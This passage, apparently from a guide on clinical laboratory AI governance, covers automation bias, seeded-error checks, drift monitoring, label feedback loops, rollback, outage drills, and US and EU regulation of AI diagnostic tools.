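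Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad recommend reporting false releases and false holds separately, along with results for critical values and for cases that specialists find difficult. A false hold takes up some minutes of staff time, while a false release may harm a patient. Both rates depend on whose judgement counts as correct. *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* (Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues, 2022) compared release rules with human reviewers on 328 reports and found agreement ranging from 79% to 88%.

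After auto-release begins, staff should reread a random share of the released results. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial run in which fixed rules released 4,540 thyroid results. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of them and found no errors. By the rule of three, this is compatible with an error rate of up to 2%. The system then released 43,224 results in three months, so the sample alone couldn't rule out more than 800 errors among them. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviews without an error, which a laboratory can reach over a year.

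### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have corrected it. This bias is the main weakness of having a person confirm the AI's answer, because a wrong label can lead the reviewer to make the same mistake.

AI labels can still help overall. In *Artificial intelligence of digital morphology analyzers* (2023), Xing, Liu and colleagues had five junior and five intermediate technologists classify white blood cells from 102 patients, first with AI labels and then without. With the labels, sensitivity for blasts rose from 65% to 80% in the junior group and from 78% to 87% in the intermediate group. The average time per smear fell from 270 seconds to 55.

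The exception was abnormal lymphocytes, a varied group of cells that the AI often misclassified. When the more experienced technologists used this label, they were right 37% of the time without AI and 72% with it. The juniors were right 48% of the time without AI and 46% with it, and two of the five did worse with AI. A difference this small could be due to chance, but it fits Xing and colleagues' warning that wrong labels may mislead staff with less training, who are also the most likely to welcome the help.

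At about 200 cells per smear, 55 seconds allows roughly a quarter of a second per cell. That is enough time to scan a group of similar cells for one that looks out of place, but not to classify each cell independently. Some of the time saving may also come from the order of the cells, which the researchers shuffled for the round without AI. The results don't show how often the technologists accepted a wrong label, the figure a laboratory would most want to know.

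In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Reading an X-ray differs from sorting cells, and the radiologists knew that no patient depended on their answers. Even so, this is strong evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it, and that a specialist's signature on an AI reading isn't equivalent to a second opinion.

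### Loss of skill

People who stop doing a task may get worse at it, which matters when the software fails or can't handle a case. Evidence from laboratories is thin, and the closest comparison is colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel on live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

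This is another before-and-after comparison, with the same weakness as the one on kidney stones. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The result is a reason for a laboratory to measure its own staff's skill, but it doesn't prove that AI damages that skill.

The risk also depends on which cases people stop reading. At Mayo, the technologists still read the difficult stones, so experienced staff may keep the skills that matter most. New staff have a harder time because they no longer see hundreds of ordinary spectra before seeing an unusual one. They will have to read every spectrum if the software fails for a day.

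A laboratory can deal with this by sending a random 5% of the cases that qualify for auto-release to a person who reads them without seeing the AI's answer. With Mayo's numbers, that would be about five stones a day. These readings would keep staff in practice, serve as the random check on auto-release, and provide human answers that the AI hasn't influenced, which the laboratory will need if it retrains the model.

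### When a human check is a real safeguard

Whether checkers work independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose the first reader makes one error in 100 samples. A second reader who works independently and catches 90% of those errors leaves one error in 1,000 samples. If the second reader sees the first answer and catches only half, one in 200 gets through. The same arithmetic applies when the first reader is an AI. The software can hide the AI's answer until the person has recorded their own, then send any disagreement to a third reader. This takes longer than confirming the AI's answer, so it makes sense to reserve it for results where an error would do the most harm.

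The reviewer also needs enough time. Most systems record when a person opens and approves a result, so a manager can see whether staff approve protein curves in two seconds each. If they do, the usual cause is workload. Flagging fewer cases may help, because a reviewer who has to dismiss 130 disagreements to find one error will be tempted to dismiss the next disagreement too.

The person on shift must be able to stop a result without permission. In the case of the impossible urine protein, the doctor had questioned the report, but the laboratory worker who received the complaint couldn't find the cause and didn't tell the quality supervisor until a week later. Whatever formal responsibility the laboratory director carries, staff on a night shift need the phone number of someone who can investigate and a button that holds the report. They should also be able to switch off auto-release for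 a whole test if several results look wrong.

The laboratory can measure whether staff checks work by adding test cases with known wrong answers, without telling staff which cases they are. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A laboratory could take old protein curves with a confirmed spike, attach the AI label "normal" and mix them into the daily list under invented patient names. The software must keep these cases out of real patient records. The cases should include mistakes that the tool makes, such as missing a small M-protein in the beta region, because absurd errors are easier to catch.

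If staff catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. The true rate in routine work may be lower, since people pay more attention when they know they may be tested. Seeding a few errors a week gives a usable estimate within months. The results should go to the whole team, so that nobody has a reason to hide a miss.

If reviewers catch only 50% of the tool's errors, the laboratory can give them more time or hide the tool's answer until they have recorded their own. If neither helps, the laboratory should stop counting the review as a safeguard and require the same evidence for the tool as it would for auto-release.

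## Monitoring the tool and controlling changes to it

Validation and seeded errors show how well a tool and its reviewers work at the time of the test. Afterwards, the laboratory opens new batches of reagent, replaces instruments and takes on new clinics, and the supplier updates the software. Changes like these can alter the tool's performance over time, which is called drift. Drift can happen even if nobody changes the model, because the same model will make different mistakes on different data.

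According to *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, many healthcare organisations lack the infrastructure to keep evaluating their AI systems. Laboratories have an advantage because they already run controls on their analysers every day. Raymond (2026) argues in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* that laboratories should govern AI like their other instruments instead of treating it as an IT problem.

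### How changes appear in the data

Two checks help to locate a fault. The first uses a known sample, a tube or slide with an established answer, which goes through the instrument and then the tool. The second uses a stored test case, a saved file such as a digital protein curve, which goes through the software alone. If the results for both change, the software has probably changed. If only the known sample's result changes, the fault is more likely in the reagent, the calibration or the instrument. If neither changes but the tool suddenly flags more patient samples, the patients may be different.

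| What changed | What the laboratory would probably see |
|---|---|
| Reagent batch or calibration | A step in patients' average results and in the flag rate on the day of the change |
| Instrument | The same step, but only in samples from that instrument |
| Patients | More or fewer flags, mostly from certain wards or clinics |
| Report format or unit | Missing or impossible values, or a jump in rejected samples |
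| Model or its settings | Different answers to stored test cases |
| Staff response | More or fewer overrides, or shorter reviews, while the tool's answers stay the same |

Known samples can miss a reagent problem, because artificial control material doesn't always react to a new batch as patients' blood does. When a new batch arrives, it is safer to run some leftover patient samples with the old and new batches and compare the tool's answers as well as the measured values.

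A small shift in a test's results is easier to see in an average than in a single result. Suppose calcium varies among a laboratory's patients with a standard deviation of 0.15 mmol/L. Nobody would notice a shift of 0.05 mmol/L in one patient's result. The average of 100 patients has a standard deviation of 0.15 ÷ √100 = 0.015 mmol/L, so the same shift moves the average by more than three standard deviations. Laboratories call monitoring patient averages in this way patient-based real-time quality control. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe versions that use machine learning to predict what the results should look like. In a comparison on six tumour markers, at a target false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a neural network reduced by an average of 62% the number of patient results affected before detection.

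Averages also shift when the mix of patients changes, even though nothing is wrong with the measurement. If a hospital opens a myeloma clinic, for example, a tool that reads protein curves should flag more curves. But a change in patients can also make a tool unreliable. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, sepsis alerts behaved differently during the first wave of COVID-19, and one hospital temporarily switched its alerts off.

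### A routine of daily, weekly and yearly checks

Each morning, before auto-release begins, staff can run a known sample and have the software process a few dozen stored cases. Borderline cases are the most useful because a small change in the model affects them first. Staff should compare both the probabilities and the final answers with those from earlier runs. If a stored curve's probability of "normal" drops from 0.97 to 0.91, the software will still release the result at a threshold of 0.90, so comparing only the final answers would miss the change.

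Ünlü Gül and colleagues created 720 simulated results that covered every decision rule in their autoverification system. A laboratory can keep such a set and rerun it after each change. A learned model has no list of rules to cover, so its test cases should come from the list of possible failures that the laboratory wrote before validation.

The limits set for the flag rate need to allow for chance. Suppose a tool normally flags 6% of curves and the laboratory runs 200 a day. It will flag about 12 on an average day, but anything from 2 to 22 lies within three standard deviations. A rise to 9% adds only six flags a day, too few to stand out. Over a week with 1,000 curves, the expected number is 60 and the limits are about 38 and 82, so the 90 flags expected at the higher rate would stand out. Weekly counts are therefore better for detecting slow drift, while daily counts are suited to catching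 sudden failures.

The override rate, the share of the tool's answers that staff change, is harder to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the tool may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. Seeded errors help distinguish the two, because reviewers who have stopped checking will miss them.

The laboratory can add external proficiency samples a few times a year. An organiser sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers, as in the survey of nine kidney-stone laboratories. This can expose a mistake shared by all the laboratory's own checks, such as a mislabelled reference spectrum. Proficiency samples work less well for tools that combine results over time, since a single sample can't test a model that compares a patient's last three blood counts. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* recommends creating external quality-assessment programmes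 for AI. Until a suitable one exists, laboratories with the same tool can exchange difficult samples.

### Scenario-based quality control

One known value is enough for a control for a single substance, but a model that combines many results, perhaps from different dates, needs a control closer to a patient's full set of results. In June 2026, Van Rossum and Van Delft proposed scenario-based multiparametric quality control for such models. Their example is mSTOP, which uses results collected over time from patients with lung cancer to predict who will not respond to immunotherapy.

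As the medical education site Omnicuris describes the method, the scenarios come from the model's original clinical validation study. The laboratory specifies them in advance, then compares the current input and output values with the established ones, preferably automatically. This is meant to check both the model and the computer systems around it.

Checking both the model's inputs and its output helps a laboratory find the cause of a fault. Suppose a patient in the validation study had marker values of 4.0, 6.5 and 9.0 on three dates, and the model gave a probability of 0.84 that treatment would fail. The laboratory sends these values through the live system as a test patient. If the last value reaches the model as 0.9, the fault lies in the data transfer. If all three values arrive correctly but the probability is 0.71, the model or its settings have changed. Checking only the output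 would not distinguish these causes, and it could miss a transfer fault that makes little difference to this patient but would matter for another.

The scenarios can only show that the system still behaves as it did at validation. Because they contain old data, someone also has to look at current results to check whether that behaviour still suits today's patients and reagents.

### How many released results to re-read

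Suppose 0.1% of a laboratory's auto-released results are wrong, and the laboratory wants to detect a rise to 0.5%. A person re-reads a random sample of the released results without seeing the AI's answers. By the rule of three, a sample of 600 would very probably include at least one error if the rate had risen to 0.5%. But it would also include at least one error 45% of the time if the rate were still 0.1%, so a laboratory that stopped the tool after one error would often do so when the error rate hadn't risen.

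To find a better limit, let *m* be the expected number of errors, which is the number of re-readings multiplied by the error rate. The chance of finding fewer than four errors is approximately:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6)

With 1,350 re-readings, *m* is 1.35 at the old rate and 6.75 at the higher one. The formula gives a 95% chance of fewer than four errors at the old rate and a 10% chance at the higher one. An alarm set at four errors would therefore go off wrongly about 5% of the time and detect the rise about 90% of the time.

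| Results re-read | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance of an alarm at 0.1% | Chance of an alarm at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 600 | 1 | 45% | 95% |
| 600 | 2 | 12% | 80% |
| 1,350 | 4 | 5% | 90% |

These numbers are correct only if the re-reader catches every error. If the re-reader catches 80% of errors, the laboratory needs about 1,700 re-readings to get the same result.

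Staff can raise the alarm as soon as they find the fourth error, which takes 800 re-readings on average at the higher rate. If they re-read 5% of released results, the laboratory will have released 16,000 by then, 80 of them wrong. A large laboratory will reach that point sooner than a small one, but with the same number of wrong results. At about 100 results a day, roughly the volume at Mayo in the first months of auto-release, releasing 16,000 results would take more than five months. Re-reading 20% instead would reduce the number of wrong results to about 20.

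Random re-reading is therefore too slow to be the only protection, although it is the only check here that measures the error rate. Laboratories can reasonably re-read a large share of results in the first weeks and after every change, then reduce it. The daily checks should catch sudden faults in the meantime.

### Limits that stop auto-release

Ünlü Gül and colleagues' system stops autoverification for all samples if 24 hours pass without control results or if any control rule fails. Treating a missing control as a failure is a good principle to copy, because otherwise a monitoring system that has stopped working looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong.

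For an AI reader, the laboratory could stop auto-release at once if a control fails, a stored case gets a different answer without a planned update, a result appears under the wrong patient, or a fourth error turns up among the re-read results. A weekly flag rate outside its limits usually calls for an investigation first, as the cause may be a new clinic. When auto-release stops, staff can go back to reading every sample while the tool keeps running silently.

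A good practical reason to check often is that, after a stop, someone has to review the results the laboratory has released since the last successful check. With 100 releases a day, a daily check leaves about 100 results to review and a monthly check about 3,000.

Westgard (2025), in *PT/EQA/QC*, asks why the power to withdraw a poor test method is so weak despite all the institutions and regulations. An automatic stop avoids some of this difficulty, because nobody has to be persuaded before the software holds the next result. The laboratory should still decide in advance who may restart the software and on what evidence.

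### The label feedback loop

A laboratory that finds drift may want to retrain the model on recent results, but this can backfire if the tool has influenced those results. The Mayo Clinic group behind the kidney-stone tool reported such a case in 2026, after retraining a system already in clinical use. Day and colleagues called the problem an AI label feedback loop. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad explain that the AI influenced how people classified samples, and that those classifications were then used to retrain the model and affected how well the updated version appeared to perform.

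Suppose an old model misreads 100 of 1,000 spectra. Staff see its answers, correct 50 of the errors, accept the other 50 and make no other mistakes. The laboratory's records then contain 950 correct readings and 50 errors, and all 50 errors match the old model's answers. A new model misreads only 40 of the same spectra, none of them among those 50.

| Model | Truly correct, of 1,000 | Matches the laboratory's records |
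|---|---|---|
| Old model | 900 | 950 |
| Better new model | 960 | 910 |
| New model that repeats the 50 accepted errors and makes no others | 950 | 1,000 |

The better model makes 60 fewer errors than the old one, but it seems to make 40 more when tested against records that include the old model's accepted errors. A model trained on these records could learn those errors, and would then get a perfect score when tested against the same records. Auto-release makes the problem worse because the records then contain the AI's answers without any human corrections.

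Generated text can cause a similar loop. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* that AI-generated content is entering medical records, where developers may use it to train later models. A laboratory that uses a language model to draft comments should therefore label those comments as AI-generated.

### Earlier simulations of the problem

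Years before Mayo's report, *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used intensive-care data to simulate feedback loops, in which a model's predictions influence its future training labels. When clinicians in the simulation always adopted the model's answer, the false-positive rate kept growing with each update. An accepted false alarm enters the records as a true case, so the next model learns to flag more patients like that one. The researchers proposed discarding samples whose labels were probably wrong.

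In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated a different mechanism, in which the labels are correct but the tool has changed the outcome. A model predicts that a patient will die, staff treat her more intensively, and she survives. Her record now pairs a dangerous pattern of results with a good outcome. A model retrained on enough such records underestimates the danger of that pattern.

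In one simulation, Vaid and colleagues assumed that only 5% of the model's correct alarms prevented a death, and they set the alarm threshold for 90% sensitivity. After one retraining, specificity fell from 44% to 27%, so false alarms would rise from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. Leaving out the patients whose care had changed, or marking them in the data, did not fully restore specificity.

That drop is probably larger than most laboratories should expect. Specificity fluctuated considerably between rounds, and averaged over all rounds it fell from 0.60 to 0.48. The simulation also turned 1% of correct low-risk predictions into deaths, to represent patients who received less attention, so prevented deaths may not explain the whole effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, a model a Toronto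 hospital uses to predict when ward patients will get worse. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often the model prevented harm. With realistic values, each retraining reduced the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over time.

Successful treatment can distort monitoring even when nobody retrains the model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If staff prevent the drop, the alert looks like a false alarm and the model seems to overestimate the risk. A laboratory that responded by raising the alert threshold would lose some of the alerts that help patients.

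### Keeping readings that the AI has not influenced

For tools that read curves, spectra or images, the remedy is a set of readings by people who haven't seen the AI's answer. Treating the patient can't change a spectrum already recorded, so an expert can still read it independently years later. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest that laboratories may need such datasets to judge later versions of a model objectively.

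The random re-readings described above can supply them, at about 1,800 a year if staff do five a day. The laboratory should label each stored reading as human alone, human with the AI's answer visible, or AI alone. It should reserve some of the independent readings for testing and never train on them. Rare types need extra samples, since a random set may contain almost none.

If the laboratory only wants to know which of two models is better, it can re-read just the samples on which they disagree. Where the models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those samples don't affect the comparison. In the example above, the two models can disagree on at most 140 of the 1,000 spectra. Re-reading only these samples doesn't measure either model's error rate, because it leaves out the mistakes they share.

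A related study of eye screening, *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, recommends re-reading about 5% of the images with disagreement as a quality check. That may be enough to discover that the labels are unreliable, but in a small laboratory 5% of 140 spectra would be seven, which is too few to choose between two models.

Independent re-reading doesn't solve the problem for prediction tools, because a record can't show whether a treated patient would otherwise have developed sepsis. ACP Internist reports that Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence clinical decisions, since most proposed corrections depend on this information. The laboratory would need clinicians' help, because its system doesn't show what happened after an alert. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled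 tools* warns that updates based on such outcomes may remove useful signals from the model, and that suitable methods still need research.

### Versions, rollback and revalidation

With each result, the laboratory should record the model version, the threshold, and the version of the software that cleaned the signal. For a language model, it should also record the prompt, the generation settings and the version of any documents the model searched. If staff later find a fault in one version, they can then identify the affected reports without checking every report.

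Rollback means returning to the previous version of the tool. It works only if the laboratory or supplier has kept that version and its settings, and staff should test the rollback before they need it. Rollback may also be impossible if the laboratory replaced its analyser in the same week as the update, because the old model may not suit the new instrument's data. Changing one thing at a time avoids this and makes it easier to find the cause of a problem.

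The amount of testing after a change should depend on what the change could affect. Full validation every time would be excessive and would give laboratories a reason to postpone useful security updates. If an update only alters the screen layout, rerunning the stored cases and checking that staff still understand the display is probably enough. A new reagent batch calls for testing known samples and comparing the old and new batches on leftover patient samples.

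A retrained model, a different threshold or a rewritten prompt can change which patients the tool flags. The laboratory should test these changes on samples that weren't used to develop them, then run the new version alongside the old one without using its results. The laboratory should repeat the original validation if the tool will be used with a new type of instrument or a new patient group, such as children, or will move from giving advice to releasing results automatically, because the original validation didn't cover these uses. Regulators approve some manufacturers' plans for future updates, but an approved plan doesn't show how an update performs on local samples.

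Small changes to the tool can add up. Five updates may each alter 1% of its answers and pass as minor, although together they could alter nearly 5%. A laboratory can catch this better by comparing each new version with the one it originally validated as well as with the version before it.

### Language models that change without notice

Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad point out that suppliers of commercial language models may change the model, its training or its safety mechanisms. A laboratory may not hear about these changes. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* notes that healthcare organisations may have limited access to information about changes to systems they already use.

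The contract should name a fixed version of the model and require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing it. The supplier may eventually retire that version, so the notice period has to be long enough for the laboratory to validate the replacement. If the supplier won't agree to either condition, the laboratory should use the model only for drafts that a specialist corrects.

The laboratory also needs its own way to notice a change in the model. Staff can send it the same set of test reports every day and check a few facts in each answer, such as whether the comment names the right abnormal values and advises the right urgency. Comparing the full text wouldn't work, because the wording varies even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose 2% of the answers failed this check during validation. About four failures in 200 test answers would then be normal. If the answers were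 independent, ten or more failures would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so ten would be a reasonable point at which to stop using the model.

### Working without the tool

Every tool will be unavailable at some point, because of a network failure, a cyberattack, a failed update or the laboratory's own decision to suspend it. The laboratory then needs staff who can read samples without the tool, and the written procedure, reference library and software licences they used before it was introduced. If a manager has cut these to save money, the laboratory may be unable to read samples during an outage.

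The fallback also needs enough staff time. If the tool normally releases 100 results a day and a person needs five minutes for each, an outage adds more than eight hours of work a day. The laboratory can agree in advance which samples staff will read first, which can wait, and which other laboratory will take the rest. For example, staff would need to read a blood film from a patient with suspected acute leukaemia the same day, but could usually leave kidney stones until the next.

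A planned drill shows whether the laboratory can work without the tool. Every few months, staff switch the tool off for half a day, read the samples by hand and record how long it takes. They also need to practise bringing the tool back into use, since it may otherwise reprocess samples that queued while it was off and overwrite results that staff have already released. Because staff make the drill readings without the AI, the laboratory can add them to the set it uses to test the next version.

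## Meeting the legal requirements and assigning responsibility

A tool's legal status depends mainly on its intended use, the maker's written statement of what it is for, which also guides validation. The same software for reading protein curves could reach the 68-year-old man as an approved product bought by his hospital's laboratory, as a tool built by the laboratory's own staff, or as a service a company offers him to explain his curve. The software might miss small M-proteins equally often in all three cases, but the checks it has to pass before use are very different.

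The table gives the position in December 2026. CLIA stands for the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, the US federal law on laboratory quality.

| Route | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Bought as a product | Usually FDA clearance or approval, then the laboratory's own checks under CLIA | Certificate under the diagnostics regulation, with AI Act duties from August 2028 |
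| Built in-house | CLIA, with the FDA's role uncertain since 2025 | Exemption with conditions, outside the AI Act's high-risk rules |
| Offered to patients | Depends on the company's claims | Depends on the company's claims |

### Buying a reader in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that supports decisions, provided that it meets four conditions:

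- it does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic instrument
- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional, not a patient
- the professional can review the reasons for its advice instead of relying on it

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software merely for giving a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense.

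The change doesn't help the curve reader. A protein curve is a signal from a diagnostic instrument, so the curve reader fails the first condition even if a specialist carefully checks its answers. A program has a better chance of being exempt if it takes the man's finished results, such as high calcium and high creatinine, and suggests that his doctor consider myeloma. If that program is a language model, it may not meet the fourth condition, because the reasons it gives may not be the real reasons for its suggestion.

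Another FDA guidance document, reissued in August 2025, covers updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the curve reader might allow retraining on curves from a new instrument as long as sensitivity stays above a stated limit. The laboratory should ask for a summary of the plan before buying, because it shows which parts of the tool could change after validation.

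CLIA applies once the tool is in the laboratory. The law does not mention AI, but Jansen Seheult of the Mayo Clinic told Albert that laboratories can extend it to AI, as they did to mass spectrometry and gene sequencing. He said the law leaves the sample size and study design largely to interpretation. One laboratory might test the tool on 30 M-proteins and another on 300, and both could argue that they had complied. The second would have much stronger evidence.

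FDA clearance also covers only the use the manufacturer described. If the FDA cleared the reader only for marking curves that a specialist then reads, a laboratory that released unmarked curves without a specialist reading them would have modified the test and would itself have to establish how well the modified test performs.

Many US laboratories meet CLIA requirements through accreditation by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors use detailed checklists. CAP already expects full validation of purchased AI tools. Newitt (2026) reports that CAP revised the digital pathology section for the 2025 edition partly because of developments in AI. The changes she describes concern remote review of images and data, and none is specific to AI. They still affect a specialist who reads protein curves at home. The test report must identify where the reading took place, by address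 or code, and a site with its own CLIA certificate counts as a separate laboratory.

The 2025 checklists also contain an "AI disclaimer". The College of American Pathologists (2025) explained in a podcast that it forbids using AI to manipulate the text of the checklists, which CAP owns. The disclaimer does not apply to tools that read patients' results.

States can add their own requirements. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires the laboratory director to approve the validation of digital pathology, and warns that an algorithm that helps a pathologist make a diagnosis may need FDA approval. Although this part of the standards covers digital images rather than protein curves, a laboratory in New York should expect an inspector to ask about the FDA status of any AI reader.

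### Building one in the United States

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses itself. For decades the FDA claimed authority over these tests but mostly chose not to use it. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in medical device requirements for them over four years. On 31 March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are professional services, not devices, and that Congress had placed them under CLIA. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its regulations.

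A laboratory could plausibly conclude that its home-made curve reader needs no FDA involvement if the software is one step in a test that the laboratory performs and interprets itself. But the case was about laboratory tests in general, and the court didn't settle when software is a device in its own right. The 2016 law still leaves software that analyses instrument signals within the definition of a device. The laboratory's position would also weaken if it licensed the reader to another hospital, because it would then be supplying a product.

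William Jeck of Duke University told Albert that there are not yet formal requirements for turning an algorithm into a laboratory-developed test. For now, the laboratory director's signature may be the only approval that a system built in-house receives. A careful director would get legal advice before signing and keep validation evidence that an outside reviewer could follow, in case the rules change.

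### Buying one in Europe

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) sorts diagnostic products, including software, into classes A to D by increasing risk. Products in class B or higher must be assessed before sale by a notified body, an independent organisation appointed by a national authority. A curve reader would normally be in class B, or in class C if its maker intends it for diagnosing or screening for cancer. Two suppliers could therefore sell nearly identical software in different classes.

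A laboratory should ask which law the AI system was certified under. Some older products are still on sale under the previous directive, which let manufacturers certify most diagnostic products themselves. The transition period for these older products ends in December 2028 for class C and December 2029 for class B.

The AI Act adds a second set of rules. A diagnostic product that is itself an AI system counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. According to MDCG (2025), the coordination group of national device authorities, this covers classes B, C and D. The group's guidance isn't legally binding, but manufacturers and notified bodies are likely to follow it. The manufacturer of a high-risk tool must check the training data for bias and design the tool so that it keeps logs automatically and people can oversee it. The laboratory must follow the instructions for use, put competent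 people in charge of oversight and keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties have not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed them by a year for diagnostic products.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI, and telling people when they are dealing with a chatbot |
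| 2 December 2026 | Marking AI-generated text, for systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in diagnostic products |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

A tool on the market before August 2028 has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives suppliers a reason to launch before that date and then leave the tool unchanged, even if they could improve it. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new curves would count as a significant change. The 2030 deadline for systems used by public authorities applies even to unchanged systems, so a public hospital should find out whether it counts as a public authority for this purpose.

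The amendment also makes one part of validation easier. To check whether a tool misses more M-proteins in one ethnic group, a laboratory needs sensitive personal data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the legal basis for using such data to detect bias previously covered only providers of high-risk systems, and the amended Act extends it. The use must be strictly necessary, and the laboratory has to consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, limit access to the sensitive data and delete it promptly.

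A laboratory can also take on a manufacturer's obligations by accident, because under the IVDR they apply to anyone who changes the intended purpose of a product already on the market. A laboratory could do this by automatically releasing results from an AI system certified only to assist a specialist.

### Building one in Europe

The IVDR has an exemption for tools that a hospital or other health institution makes and uses itself. To qualify, the institution must work under a quality management system, publish a declaration about the tool and review experience from its use. Its laboratory must comply with the standard ISO 15189 or with equivalent national rules. The institution may not make the tool on an industrial scale or transfer it to another legal entity. From 31 December 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

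MDCG lists in-house tools under this exemption as outside the AI Act's high-risk category because no notified body assesses them. The curve reader would therefore be high-risk as a product but not when a hospital builds it. The risk to the man is the same in both cases, so the difference makes sense only if the hospital's own quality system assesses the tool as a notified body would have.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the IVDR that would widen the exemption. According to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, it would remove the ban on supplying other institutions and the requirement that no equivalent product exist. It would also allow change plans agreed in advance with a notified body, similar to those in the United States. Without the ban, five hospitals could share one reader, but a reader used in fifty would look much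 like a commercial product that no notified body had assessed.

On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the revision by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the members support some flexibility for in-house tools and want to remove duplicate requirements for AI devices. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December and must then negotiate with the member states, so laboratories should base their plans on the current rules.

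### ISO 15189

ISO 15189:2022 is the international quality standard for medical laboratories. Only some countries require accreditation to it, but the in-house exemption makes the standard important throughout the EU.

The standard has no requirements specific to AI, but its general requirements cover much of what a curve reader needs. The laboratory must verify a method before using it, validate it if the laboratory designed or modified it, assess the risks to patients and plan for failures. The requirements for automatic release are more specific. The laboratory must approve and validate the release criteria in advance, and staff must be able to identify which results the software held for review and to suspend automatic release quickly.

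An inspector could apply all of this to an AI reader today. But two inspectors might disagree about how many M-proteins a validation needs, or whether a model retrained on its own past answers is acceptable, because the standard isn't that detailed. The draft ISO standard on AI in medical laboratories may help, although it is meant to give general principles.

### What ADLM proposes

The Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a US professional body, wants to build on existing laboratory law instead of creating a separate system for AI. In *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight*, it asks Congress to update CLIA to cover AI explicitly. Federal agencies would work with professional societies to develop guidance on validation, and would set out the duties of laboratories, developers and healthcare organisations. Monitoring would be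 compulsory, and tools that could do more harm would receive more oversight.

One of the most useful proposals, from ADLM, is that developers give laboratories the data and technical resources needed to verify a tool independently. At present, laboratories have to negotiate for these in each contract, and small laboratories have little bargaining power.

ADLM's July 2026 report, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, calls for every tool, whether bought or built in-house, to be independently evaluated with representative patients in the institution that will use it. It also proposes external quality-assessment schemes, which would show whether one laboratory's curve reader performs worse than the same product elsewhere. Inspecting paperwork can't show this. The report also recommends that payment for AI cover the cost of governing it, because otherwise organisations have an incentive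 to introduce tools quickly and skip the checks.

ADLM represents laboratory professionals, so it unsurprisingly gives laboratories a central role. Its argument still has merit, because laboratories already run controls, investigate errors and face inspections, which few hospital IT departments do for their AI tools. The main weakness is that updating CLIA depends on Congress. The proposals also include few numbers and don't yet specify how many samples a validation needs.

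### The case against heavier rules

Every requirement costs money, which matters most for tools with modest savings. Auto-release of kidney-stone results saved the Mayo Clinic about $10,000 in six months. If an outside review and the studies to support it had cost $200,000, the savings would have taken ten years to cover them, and Mayo's laboratory handles far more stones than most. The earlier AI overread found 62 wrong reports, but it would have been even harder to justify on cost because it added work for staff. Expensive rules could therefore eliminate some of the tools that make results safer.

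In-house tools are also the only option for some patients, because companies have little reason to develop a tool for a rare condition or for a method that only a few hospitals use. The FDA estimated that complying with its 2024 rule on laboratory-developed tests would cost more than a billion dollars a year, but that the benefits would be larger. Laboratories argued that the rule would make many useful tests disappear. The court struck it down before either prediction could be tested.

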